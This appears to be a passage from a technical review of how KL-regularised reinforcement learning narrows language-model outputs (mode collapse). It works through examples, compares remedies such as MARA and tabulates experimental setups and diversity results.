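$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)(1 - p).$$

With $\pi_A = 0.2$ and $\pi_B = 0.1$, this is positive, so A's probability grows relative to B's even though both earn the same reward. This happens because the policy samples A more often and so reinforces it more often. A KL penalty pushes the ratio back, but only slowly when $\beta$ is small.

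A limited network can make the problem worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot represent the ideal policy, which keeps the reference policy's mix of right answers and drops the wrong ones. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. A varied one is right 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.0 from the reference, while a narrow one is always right and has a divergence of 2.3. The narrow policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is $1.3\beta$ larger, so it has the higher reward after the penalty whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.04.

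Reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't solve this. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies the reversed divergence, whose gradient GRPO follows when it puts $k_3$ in the loss. If the best strategy has a reward at least $\Delta$ higher than any other and has probability $\nu$ under the reference policy, then at the optimum all other strategies have a combined probability of at most $\beta(1-\nu)/\Delta$. With $\nu = 0.1$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the best strategy goes from 10% of responses under the reference policy to more than 99% at the optimum.

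Two proposed remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the good response that the reference policy finds most likely and gives every other good response a bonus for being rarer:

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $z$ is the most likely good response. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.5$, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.35, and A and B are equally likely at the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both answers about equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts the resulting pressure. Its method divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the policy chooses outcomes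 in proportion to their reward.

The loss of variety was less clear on a realistic task. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative requests with a learned reward model, then scored it with a different one:

| Method | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
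| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| MARA, swapped KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

GRPO and RLOO made the wording of answers more varied but reduced the variety in their meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer changed little relative to the standard error of about 0.25. MARA did best on most measures but did not restore the variety in meaning.

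### Algorithms and starting models in these experiments

Few of the experiments combine a recent algorithm with an SFT starting model and a separate measure of harm:

| Experiment | Algorithm | Starting model | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and proxy rewards (Gao and colleagues) | PPO | GPT-3 after SFT | Off in most runs |
| Value model as reward (*Unlocking the Critic*) | PPO's clipped objective | Qwen3-4B after SFT and PPO | Off |
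| Answering 1 or 2 (GX-Chen and colleagues) | KL-regularised policy gradient | Qwen2.5-3B | On |
| Prolonged training (ProRL) | GRPO with two of DAPO's changes | 1.5-billion-parameter model after SFT | On, with resets |

None of the four uses the full DAPO or VAPO. *Start Classifying* measured the variety of DAPO's solutions, but the training started from a pretrained model. Gao and colleagues' curve is the most detailed measurement of how quality changes as a policy moves away from an SFT model, but it was measured on GPT-3 with short responses and a learned reward. Seed1.5-Thinking combined VAPO's techniques with SFT and a partly learned reward, but ByteDance published scores only for the finished model, so they don't show how its quality or variety changed as the reward rose.
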